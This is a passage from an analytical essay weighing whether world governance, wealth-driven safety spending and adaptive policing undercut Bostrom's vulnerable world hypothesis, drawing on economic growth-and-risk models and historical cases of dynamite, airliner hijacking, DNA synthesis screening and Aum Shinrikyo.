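The world state could be quite loose. National armies could survive under a common command, most politics could stay local, and no single leader would be needed. Wendt says a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify. He guesses that a world state will emerge within "100–200(?) years", but adds that his argument doesn't depend on the date.

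The great powers are the main obstacle to a world state, because they gain least from equal treatment. Wendt expects them to give in as destructive weapons spread and smaller actors become able to threaten them, citing North Korea and al-Qaeda. His theory is awkward to use against Bostrom, because the pressure for a world state comes from the same spread of destructive power that Bostrom fears, and it has to build up before the great powers yield. The process may work as Wendt describes if the first weapons small groups acquire can only hurt a great power, but if the first one can kill a billion people, the catastrophe will arrive at the same time as the pressure.

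As evidence of a long-run tendency, Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 200. This decline is weak evidence about the next two centuries. At the same average rate, the number would take roughly another two thousand years to reach one. The number also rose during the twentieth century, as empires broke up. Wendt replies that colonized peoples had to win recognition before they could willingly join anything larger. This is plausible, but it makes his theory compatible with both a rise and a fall in the number of states. Much of the earlier consolidation also came about through conquest, which nuclear weapons have made far more dangerous.

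Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the word "inevitable". He grants that death is beyond the power of human free will and social construction, but argues that very little else is. Wendt answers objections of this kind by allowing that people can take many routes to the same end and that there can be periods of regression.

Wendt himself states a limitation that is more serious here. A plague, an asteroid or an ecological collapse could stop a world state from forming, just as an organism can die before it matures. He treats such shocks as external to the process, so he concludes that a world state will emerge if civilization lasts long enough. The dispute over Bostrom's hypothesis is about whether civilization will last that long. Wendt even suggests that painful memories, perhaps of a regional nuclear war, could push the world toward integration,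 but this requires that enough of the world survive the war to remember it.

### Bostrom's earlier forecast

Bostrom predicted political change in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), fourteen years before *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else.

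Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation-states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton form, as might a decisive lead in artificial intelligence, which the leader could use to stop others from catching up. Widespread cryptography might hinder some kinds of singleton. Support for a singleton could also grow gradually as global problems became more visible, or quickly after a catastrophe, as happened when the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

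These views are further evidence that Bostrom does not expect governance to stay fixed. But he predicts a unified world only "eventually" and gives no date, so many disasters could come first. The prediction fits his later doubts about cooperation between states if he expects unification at some point but is not confident that it will happen before somebody draws a black ball.

### A forecast of one or two centuries

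Jebari and Adler (2025) make the most direct attempt to turn these theories into a forecast about catastrophic risk, in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. They defend the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad had complained that hardly anybody explains why the risk should fall. Jebari and Adler answer that a world system of governance will probably emerge and reduce it.

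They define such a system as one that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have an authority that its members accept as legitimate for settling conflicts, and make international cooperation much easier. This covers anything from a voluntary union to a centralized world state. They take Deudney's argument about weapons from realists, who explain state behavior by the search for security under anarchy, and Wendt's argument about recognition from constructivists, who put more weight on shared ideas and identities.

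In the third group, the liberal theories, the main causes of integration are trade, international institutions and democracy rather than fear of weapons. Trade across borders creates demand for common rules and bodies to settle disputes, and it makes war more expensive. International institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so governments tend to stay in them and gradually become more closely tied together. Democracies seldom fight each other, so the spread of democracy would make further integration easier. The result would be a union so closely connected that war between its members would be virtually impossible.

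Thorstad considered whether world unity might reduce extinction risk and thought the effect would be modest. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason as the United States to care about human survival. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending the rivalry that drives states to build dangerous weapons and neglect safety. That seems a good answer, since a state may care a great deal about human survival and still join an arms race because it fears losing.

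The forecast itself is weaker. Jebari and Adler first speak of one or two centuries, but later say that nobody can tell with any certainty whether a system will take centuries or millennia. They argue only that a few centuries is more likely. They extrapolate from two trends. World trade rose from about 25 percent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022, and international institutions such as the International Criminal Court multiplied over roughly the same period. Fifty years is a short basis for a forecast spanning centuries, and institutions can decay. Deudney observes that the arms control built during and just after the Cold War has been breaking down since about 2000.

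The agreement among the three schools is also less impressive than it looks. Wendt builds on Deudney, so their arguments are not independent, and Deudney is defending a design more than making a prediction. Other realists expect anarchy to continue. John Mearsheimer argues that international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and do little to change them. If he is right, more institutions would not produce a system of governance. Jebari and Adler note only that liberals dispute this. They spend longer on his claim that oceans prevent any state from dominating the world, and reasonably answer it by pointing to modern military technology.

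Even if the forecast is right, catastrophe could come before a world system of governance does. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant until the system arrived, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 17 percent for a wait of one century, 31 percent for two and 42 percent for three. Devastation that meets Bostrom's lower threshold would presumably be more likely. A partly built system might reduce the danger, so these figures could be too high, but Jebari and Adler do not estimate how much it would help. A system due in 2150 would not help against a weapon that was discovered earlier and spread within months.

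### Would such a system leave the default condition?

A world system of governance would help with the second of Bostrom's three features, the limited capacity for global governance, but it might not help enough. Bostrom asks for a mechanism that works reliably when states' vital security interests are at stake, and a system could "significantly reduce" the risk of war while still failing in the worst crises. A world state as Wendt defines it would probably meet this standard, but a looser union might not.

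The first feature, limited preventive policing, could survive almost unchanged. Jebari and Adler set terrorism aside because terrorist attacks are unlikely to cause extinction. That is reasonable for present weapons, but it leaves out Bostrom's Type-1 dangers. Wendt's world state has a similar gap. He expects some violence to continue and says the world state would treat it as crime, but a politically united world could still be unable to stop one person from causing devastation with a pathogen.

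A singleton comes closest to a full exit, because Bostrom defines it by its ability to solve global coordination problems and suppress threats to itself, including internal ones. It is also the outcome people have most reason to fear. If one state today adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would have none of these corrections.

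### Adaptation with only one trial

Another common reason for expecting institutions to keep up is that societies have adapted to every previous danger. According to this argument, societies with bad practices fail, while those with better ones survive and spread. In studies of cultural evolution, this process helps to explain how people learned to live in deserts and the Arctic.

Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, call the optimistic version of this view "Panglossian", after Voltaire's character who thought everything was for the best. Most of their argument applies beyond climate change. They say that cultural evolution does not guarantee outcomes that benefit whole groups, and makes them likely only in very special circumstances. A practice can spread because it helps each participant relative to the others, while leaving everybody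 worse off. In an arms race, for instance, neither side can safely stop alone. Societies can also get stuck in arrangements that most members would like to leave, or change more slowly than their surroundings. Groups that learn by conforming to established practice may keep it until they die out.

Selection among societies improves institutions only if there are many societies and some survive when others fail. If a technology can devastate the whole world, all societies can fail together, leaving no successful neighbor whose institutions the others could copy. Past success is also a biased guide, because people can ask whether their civilization has always adapted only if it has not yet been destroyed.

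Wendt avoids part of this difficulty by comparing the international system to a single developing organism, not to a population under selection. A puppy becomes a dog without competing against other puppies. But puppies develop reliably because natural selection shaped the process over a long line of ancestors, most of whose variations failed. The international system has no such ancestors. Wendt also relies on selection when he suggests that states which defend each other will survive better than those that do not. That can work while there are many states and wars destroy only some of them.

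Governments can still adapt by learning from small accidents, near misses and each other's mistakes, and by acting on dangers that have not yet hurt anybody. Barrett and Armstrong want deliberate changes to the rules and incentives under which states and firms compete, because they do not expect competition to produce such changes by itself.

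## Do societies buy more safety as they grow richer?

Economists have a different reason to expect protection to keep up with danger. People spend money on safety or give up profitable but risky activities, and in many standard models they sacrifice a larger share of their income this way as they grow richer. This is because an extra thousand dollars matters less to someone who is already rich, and staying alive to enjoy their wealth matters more. If this also holds for dangers to civilization, the technology that creates the dangers also makes people rich enough to want protection from them.

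### Jones's game of Russian roulette

The economist Charles Jones worked out this effect for threats to life in general. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, begins with a person who lives for one period and has to decide whether to do research. The research will probably raise consumption by a fixed percentage, but with a small probability π it will kill the researcher. Research is worth the risk as long as

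percentage gain in consumption > π/(1 − π) × (value of life ÷ consumption),

where the value of life is what one period of being alive is worth, measured in consumption.

The answer depends on a parameter, γ, that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is below 1, the value of life rises only in step with consumption, so a gamble that was worth taking once is always worth taking. If γ is 1 or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so each generation is less willing to gamble than the last, and eventually one stops doing research altogether. Nobody in the model cares about future generations, so people stop only because their own lives have become too good to risk.

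Jones then assumes that research can save lives as well as endanger them. Scientists and workers can produce ordinary goods or life-saving ones, such as vaccines, seatbelts and pollution scrubbers. If γ is high enough, it is best to move more and more of them into life-saving work, and consumption grows more slowly than it could, perhaps at 1 percent a year instead of 4. The journal version, Jones (2016), keeps this conclusion.

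Some evidence supports the effect. In a short summary of this research, also called *Life and Growth*, Jones notes that health spending has risen as a share of GDP in every OECD country with data. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a similar "pivot to safety". The health figures are better evidence about private safety than about the safety of civilization, because patients get most of the benefit of their own treatment. Jones deliberately sets aside cases where people's safety depends on what others do, though he says these may be particularly important for existential risks.

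### When risk rises and then falls

Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the model to catastrophes that would end human civilization. In the first version, Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard rate, meaning the chance of catastrophe per year, is

hazard = k × C^ε ÷ H^β.

Here C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, and k is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety goods lower it.

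Aschenbrenner compares two policies. Under the first, the world always devotes the same fraction of its workers and scientists to safety, which is close to what critics accuse Bostrom of assuming. If ε is greater than β, the hazard grows without limit. Under the second policy, a planner moves people into safety work as the world gets richer. With the same technology, the hazard can rise at first and then fall toward zero. But if ε is too far above β, the hazard keeps growing even when nearly everyone works on safety, and catastrophe is certain. Aschenbrenner found this case "surprisingly possible" on the sparse evidence available.

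The later model is simpler. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop the two sectors and let technology grow at a constant rate. Their hazard rate is

hazard = k × A^α × x^β,

with these ingredients:

- *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much the world could consume if it ignored safety.
- *x* is the share of that amount the world does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods.
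- α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology if policy stays the same. A 1 percent advance raises it by about α percent.
- β measures how fast the hazard falls when the world cuts *x*.

A planner chooses *x* at each moment, weighing present consumption against the value of the future, which the planner may discount at any positive rate. While the world is poor, the planner sacrifices no consumption and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts cutting *x*. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, fast enough that the total risk over all future time is finite and humanity has some chance of never destroying itself. Consumption keeps growing throughout, but more slowly than technology.

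Economists call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop. The pattern requires β to be greater than α. Otherwise, even a world that spent every gain from new technology on safety could reduce the hazard only by also cutting its consumption, eventually to nothing.

It also requires γ to be greater than 1. The planner keeps cutting *x* until the benefit of consuming 1 percent more equals the harm from a 1 percent higher hazard, and that harm is the hazard times the value of the future. When γ is greater than 1, life can only get so good, so the value of the future levels off while the benefit of consuming 1 percent more shrinks toward zero. The benefit and the harm can then stay equal only if the hazard shrinks too. When γ is less than 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of extra consumption,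 and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain eventually. Most empirical estimates put γ above 1.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which begins in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts falling around 2049. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. They chose several of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so neither 2049 nor 65 percent is a forecast.

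In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the newest version of this argument, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put more weight on the speed of growth. They object that earlier work treated stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, stagnation leaves people exposed to it, while growth can bring technical solutions and greater willingness to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

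### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and the example simplifies the 2024 model by holding the value of the future constant. Let γ = 2, α = 1 and β = 2. A year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, so it approaches 1 as consumption rises. The hazard is 0.000125 × A × x² per year, and the future is worth 62.5 years of the best possible life. The expected loss from one year's hazard is therefore 62.5 × 0.000125 × A × x², or Ax²/128. The planner chooses *x*, which cannot exceed 1, to maximize

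1 − 1/(Ax) − Ax²/128.

Setting the derivative to zero gives x³ = 64/A². When *A* is 8 or less, this solution for *x* is at least 1, so the planner consumes everything.

| Technology (A) | Share consumed (x) | Consumption | Hazard per year | Hazard if x stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 1/4 | 16 | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 512 | 1/16 | 32 | 0.025% | 6.4% |

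The last column shows the hazard if technology advances while policy stays fixed. By the bottom row, it is 256 times the hazard under the planner. Treating that column as a forecast would be the mistake that the static-baseline objection describes.

To get the planner's level of safety in the bottom row, though, the world gives up fifteen-sixteenths of what it could consume. By comparison, Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures aimed mainly at smaller disasters. But even a far larger figure would be a tiny share of the world economy.

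### A world without a planner

No one decides how much the whole world spends on safety. The researcher Carl Shulman considers it a fatal weakness to treat policy as a single global decision, which he says is "assuming away approximately all of the problem." A commenter quotes his remarks below *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner's forum post announcing the first draft. A global planner would spend nothing on nuclear arsenals and would have invested enough after SARS to stop COVID-19 early.

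Part of Shulman's complaint is that safety is a global public good. A country that reduces the risk of human extinction pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to foreigners, so each country would like the others to do the work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* gives this as one reason such risks are underregulated, and adds that many of those who would benefit have not yet been born.

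To see how much free-riding matters in the worked example, suppose the world consists of 64 identical countries, each causing 1/64 of the hazard. A country that holds back removes only 1/64 as much danger as the planner could, so its rule becomes x³ = 64 × 64/A². No country sacrifices anything until *A* reaches 64, when the hazard is 0.8 percent a year, eight times the planner's peak. After that the hazard falls, because each country is rich enough to hold back for its own sake.

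In this example, free-riding delays protection but doesn't prevent it. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, it takes about 104 years to go from 8 to 64. The delay raises the chance of catastrophe during that time to about 30 percent, compared with 7 percent under the planner.

Shulman points out that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Getting richer does not make such a weapon easier to give up, especially if a country's rivals are getting richer too, so the curve might never turn down.

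Recent work on races to build advanced AI gives mixed results. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, finds that if racing is what raises the racers' consumption, they eventually become rich enough to stop, but they often do worse than a planner would. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms and finds that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but raises the risk of disaster on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. Market structure and institutions help determine how firms trade speed against safety.

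The wealth effect can also vanish because of what a decision-maker values. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a unit of AI services has the same weight at every date, however many units people already have, so growth doesn't give anyone the reason to shift toward safety that it gives Jones's consumers. A company that cares about revenue may fit this assumption better than a household that already has most of what it wants.

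### Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument that today's high risk will be temporary, but he doubts it succeeds. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) makes three main objections to Aschenbrenner's earlier model.

He argues that the model is wrong to treat consumption as the cause of danger. Consumption drives climate change, but people who expect a catastrophe this century worry mostly about engineered pandemics and AI, where the danger comes from advances in technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to his criticism of the earlier draft. On this point they seem right, because in the newer model technology itself raises the hazard.

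Thorstad also doubts that moving people into safety work reliably produces safety. For example, deflecting an asteroid would require new technology, which some researchers fear people would be more likely to use to send asteroids toward Earth than away. The newer model leaves this doubt unresolved, because its planner can make any technology as safe as desired by cutting *x* far enough.

That is an especially strong assumption for weapons that individuals can use. When safety depends on stopping people from using something, pushing *x* toward zero requires the nearly perfect preventive policing that the semi-anarchic default condition lacks. Suppose that in the worked example governments could never get *x* below 1/4, because some people would always evade the rules. When *A* reached 512, the hazard would be 0.4 percent instead of 0.025 percent, and from then on it would rise in proportion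 to technology, however much people were willing to spend on safety.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that real societies do not allocate resources optimally, because of free-riding, cognitive biases and short election cycles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could overturn their conclusions. Thorstad also uses climate change as a partial test. He says growing wealth will not work fast enough to prevent irresponsible levels of environmental damage, though it may prevent warming of 10 to 20 degrees. Only warming on that scale would be likely to count as devastation in Bostrom's sense, so the result is more favorable to the view that wealth buys safety than it sounds.

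Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the wealth effect disappears for a disaster that amounts to a proportional cut in consumption. In models of such disasters, rich and poor people will give up the same percentage of their income to avoid losing half of it. Bostrom counts a long-lasting fall of more than half in world GDP as devastation even if few people die, and growing wealth gives people no reason to spend a larger share of their income on preventing that.

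### When the danger arrives in a jump

In the 2024 model, policy responds to new technology immediately, but whether a sudden advance makes the world safer or much more dangerous depends on how long the response takes. Suppose technology suddenly becomes ten times as powerful after the planner has begun to cut *x*. With the values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner would cut *x* by about 75 percent at once, and the hazard would fall by 37 percent. If *x* didn't change, the hazard would be ten times higher.

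Even steadily improving protection may not be enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which protection keeps improving regardless of how fast technology grows. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and *t* is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, that chance is zero.

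Bostrom's urn suggests another kind of risk, which comes from discovering a technology rather than living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each discovery carries a fixed risk and policy doesn't respond, faster progress brings the same risks sooner but leaves the total unchanged. If discoveries are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster progress adds to the total. Policy can reverse this when one safety measure covers many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does, but it helps less when every laboratory needs its own equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the overall effect is ambiguous. In the 2025 version, quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), they say that transition risk can put a limit on the safest rate of growth, but that this rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any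 risk.

How much risk existing technology carries is a matter of judgment. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's post, Trammell guesses that most of the present hazard comes from sources such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and only a little from current research. He suggests that if the hazard were 1 percent per century, stopping growth might reduce it to 0.8 percent. Someone who expects a black ball soon would attribute much more of the hazard to research.

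The planner also knows the hazard function in advance. Real people may learn how dangerous a technology is only after they depend on it or can no longer change course. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a transformative AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that rising consumption increases existential risk, so people may do nothing to reduce it. Wealth can still help against surprises if people have already spent it on general protection, such as disease surveillance and spare capacity to make vaccines. But a rich society that waits to see a danger before paying for protection gains little from its wealth if the danger strikes before the protection can be built.

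## Did policing adapt when individuals gained more destructive means?

Several inventions have already given individuals new means of destruction. Dynamite was cheap and easy to hide, armed passengers could seize an airliner, and a customer can now order DNA by mail. How police and regulators responded to these inventions bears on the first feature of the default condition, limited preventive policing.

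We can't tell from the death toll alone whether policing kept up. The toll may be low because policing improved, or because few people wanted to kill on a large scale and most of those who wanted to were bad at it. Only the first explanation would support the static-baseline objection.

| | Dynamite | Airliners | Mail-order DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means available | 1867 | Widespread by the 1950s | About 2000 |
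| First serious misuse | Bremerhaven, 1875 | First US hijacking, 1961 | None known |
| Main response | British Act of 1883; Rome conference of 1898 | Screening of all US passengers, 1973 | US purchasing rules, November 2026 |
| Response lag | 8 years to the Act, 23 to the conference | 12 years | 24 years since a warning in 2002, and still running |
| What remained | Bombings into the 1920s and beyond | A few US hijackings a year; September 11, 2001 | Privately funded buyers not covered |

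### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It was much safer to handle than pure nitroglycerin and much more powerful than gunpowder, so miners and railway builders bought large amounts of it. The first major crime committed with it was for money rather than politics. In 1875 a swindler named Alexander Keith tried to ship a time bomb on a liner from Bremerhaven, hoping to sink the ship and collect the insurance. The bomb went off on the quay and killed about 80 people.

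Irish republicans known as Fenians began bombing British cities in 1881. In March 1883 they damaged government offices in Whitehall, and soon afterwards police found a nitroglycerin factory in Birmingham. Parliament then passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single day. The Act made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances unless the owner could prove a lawful purpose. Police could therefore arrest a bomber before any bomb went off, which is preventive policing in Bostrom's sense. London's police also set up a special Irish branch that year.

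The bombings continued for a while. The historian Richard Bach Jensen writes in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* that the Fenians injured 70 people on the London Underground in 1883. In January 1885 they bombed the Tower of London and the House of Commons. By the time the campaign ended that year, police had infiltrated the groups and imprisoned many of the bombers. Irish politics was also turning toward Home Rule, but police work probably deserves a good part of the credit.

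The decline of anarchist violence is harder to credit to the police. Some anarchists hoped that spectacular attacks would rouse the public to revolt. In 1885 a Chicago anarchist newspaper printed a letter recommending dynamite over the ballot, and a year later a bomb in the city's Haymarket killed one policeman and mortally wounded seven (American Heritage, *Terrorism Revisited*, 2026). The 1893 bombing of Barcelona's Liceu opera house killed 20 people and seriously injured 50, according to Overland. Many attackers worked alone or nearly so, and Jensen (2014), in *The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses*, considers how far this was the classic age of leaderless terrorism.

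Governments reacted harshly, and sometimes made things worse. France passed emergency laws in December 1893, and on New Year's Day 1894 its police raided 552 homes. The raids achieved little and radicalized some anarchists who were still free. That June an anarchist stabbed President Carnot to death. He and the Liceu bomber both claimed to be avenging executed comrades. Such repression can make more people willing to kill, even as it imprisons some of them.

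Jensen found that 15 of 27 anarchist attackers between 1881 and 1914 had spent time abroad before they struck, so no national police force could track them all. After an anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Geneva in September 1898, 54 delegates from 21 countries met in Rome. They agreed to set up special offices to watch anarchists and drafted proposals for laws against the unauthorized possession of explosives. A secret protocol signed in St. Petersburg in 1904 arranged for states to send anarchists back to their home countries and share police information. The United States did not sign it, although an anarchist had shot President McKinley three years earlier.

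Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, attributes the decline of anarchist terrorism mainly to economic, social and political factors and to governments' efforts to play down its importance, so policing explains only part of it. The threat was also small. By common estimates, anarchist attacks outside Russia killed about 160 people between 1880 and 1914. Attackers often did not need dynamite. The killers of Carnot, Elisabeth and McKinley used a knife, a sharpened file and a pistol. Anyone determined to use dynamite could still get it. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed about 40 people, and investigators never established who had planted it.

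### Hijacking

Airport screening is a much clearer success. The first hijacking of an American airliner took place in May 1961, when a passenger forced the crew to fly to Cuba. Hijackings were rare until 1968, but over the next five years hijackers made about 30 attempts a year on American aircraft. Some wanted to reach Cuba, and others wanted a ransom.

The airlines resisted searching every passenger because of the cost and because they expected passengers to resent it. They tried using a behavioral profile to pick a few passengers to search, and the government put armed marshals on some flights. In November 1972, three hijackers threatened to crash a plane into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Within weeks, the government ordered the airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag, starting in January 1973.

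Attempts to hijack American aircraft fell from about 30 in 1972 to one or two in 1973, depending on the count. Screening may not account for the whole drop, because Cuba agreed in February 1973 to prosecute hijackers or send them back. In a 1978 study, the economist William Landes estimated that without universal screening, and with hijackers no more likely to be caught than in 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 through 1976 than the 11 that took place. By that estimate, screening and the higher chance of capture prevented roughly 80 to 85 percent of hijackings. Landes put the cost at $3 million to $9 million per hijacking deterred, in dollars of the time.

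A lack of would-be attackers cannot explain such an abrupt fall, because there had been dozens the year before. Policing improved, but mainly against people who wanted to survive. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero studied hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and found that the countermeasures they examined made non-terrorist hijackings less likely, but had no such effect on terrorist ones. A hijacker who wants a ransom will give up if he expects to be caught at the gate, but that prospect is less of a deterrent to people prepared to die, such as those who make up Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

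On September 11, 2001, 19 men took over four planes using small knives and other weapons that were mostly permitted on board, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to negotiate. After the attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock out his captain, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing himself and 149 other people.

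### Mail-order DNA

No one is known to have used purchased synthetic DNA in an attack, so governments have been responding to warnings rather than attacks. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus using published genetic information and commercially supplied DNA. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said the work was meant to warn people that terrorists could make biological weapons without obtaining a natural sample.

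Some people took the danger seriously early on, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) show in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. After the attacks of 2001, the DNA company Blue Heron agreed to test software that compared customers' orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order, licensing DNA-making machines and setting up a clearinghouse that could spot related orders at different companies. That December, Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, when almost nobody could have done it. Scientists did not publish a synthesis of horsepox, a related virus, until 2018.

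Legislators can act before a capability arrives, as they did with the smallpox law, but they drafted that law clumsily. Its definition of smallpox was so broad that it arguably covered a virus used as a vaccine, and in 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing it. That same year, a *Guardian* reporter posing as a company had a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

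The same advisers recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that complied. The government took about 20 years to put something like this into practice. The main American and European suppliers agreed on voluntary protocols in 2009, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance in 2010. As late as September 2024, no country required suppliers to screen orders, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*.

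The delay was partly defensible, since officials thought they could update voluntary guidance more easily than a law, and a 2015 review found that most suppliers were following it. But the economics of the industry discouraged screening. As DNA became cheaper, the cost of having experts review suspicious orders did not fall with it, so screening took up a growing share of the price. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automated check that was faster and cheaper. Critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months, perhaps partly because the industry cared about its reputation.

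Politics added to the delay. A framework published in 2024 would have made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding from April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and will not take full effect until October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

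The new rules are stricter than the framework they replace. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must generally run only jobs that approved software has authorized. In 2019, Bostrom suggested going further by having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service instead of letting anybody buy a machine.

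Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not follow the rules. This gap is substantial because an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out that the rules do not cover machines already in use and that DNA synthesis is not the only way to make a dangerous pathogen (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The bioengineer Drew Endy worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

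Most other countries are further behind. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list voluntary guidance in Britain, a proposed European Union law that they expect to pass in 2027, and a stalled bill in New Zealand. China and India have no screening policy, though some large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry's voluntary scheme. American rules may have some effect abroad, because buyers in the United States make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and foreign suppliers want their business. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim to have more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

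Policing of DNA sales has clearly improved, but that cannot explain why nobody has yet used purchased DNA in an attack. For most of the past two decades, a determined buyer could probably have found a supplier that did not check carefully. In 2024, researchers reported that most of the companies they had tested filled orders that should have raised concerns. The industry's consortium called the test misleading, saying the companies knew that the orders came from respected laboratories. Even if the consortium is right, nothing required companies to screen orders at all. More likely, there has been no attack because very few people wanted to make a biological weapon and those who did found it difficult.

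### Aum Shinrikyo

The failures of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo are the best evidence that the difficulty was real. The group had thousands of members, a lot of money and several trained scientists, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. In the early 1990s members tried to spread botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, and in 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of their buildings, but used a vaccine strain that could not cause the disease. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. Asahara also led a party to Zaire in 1992, apparently to obtain the Ebola virus, but did not succeed.

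Policing did very little to stop Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks. Members of the group murdered a lawyer who was working against it, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989, but the police did not move against the group for more than five years. The authorities were wary of interfering with a registered religion. The group then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. At the time of the subway attack, police were planning to raid the group's compounds two days later.

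Police pressure probably still reduced the death toll from sarin. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near one of the group's compounds. Members destroyed their stock, and they used a hurried, impure batch in the subway attack. But the failure of the biological program was almost entirely the group's own doing. If an effective pathogen had been easy to make, Aum would have had several years to make one.

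Aum's failed program is only one case, and its lessons could go out of date. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a single scientist at an American military laboratory had sent them. He had the expertise that Aum lacked, though some of the scientific evidence against him is disputed. Language models may also substantially lower the skill required to misuse genetic material, according to Epstein and colleagues. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that people need to build layers of defense now, because scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses.

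### Can one person kill more people than before?

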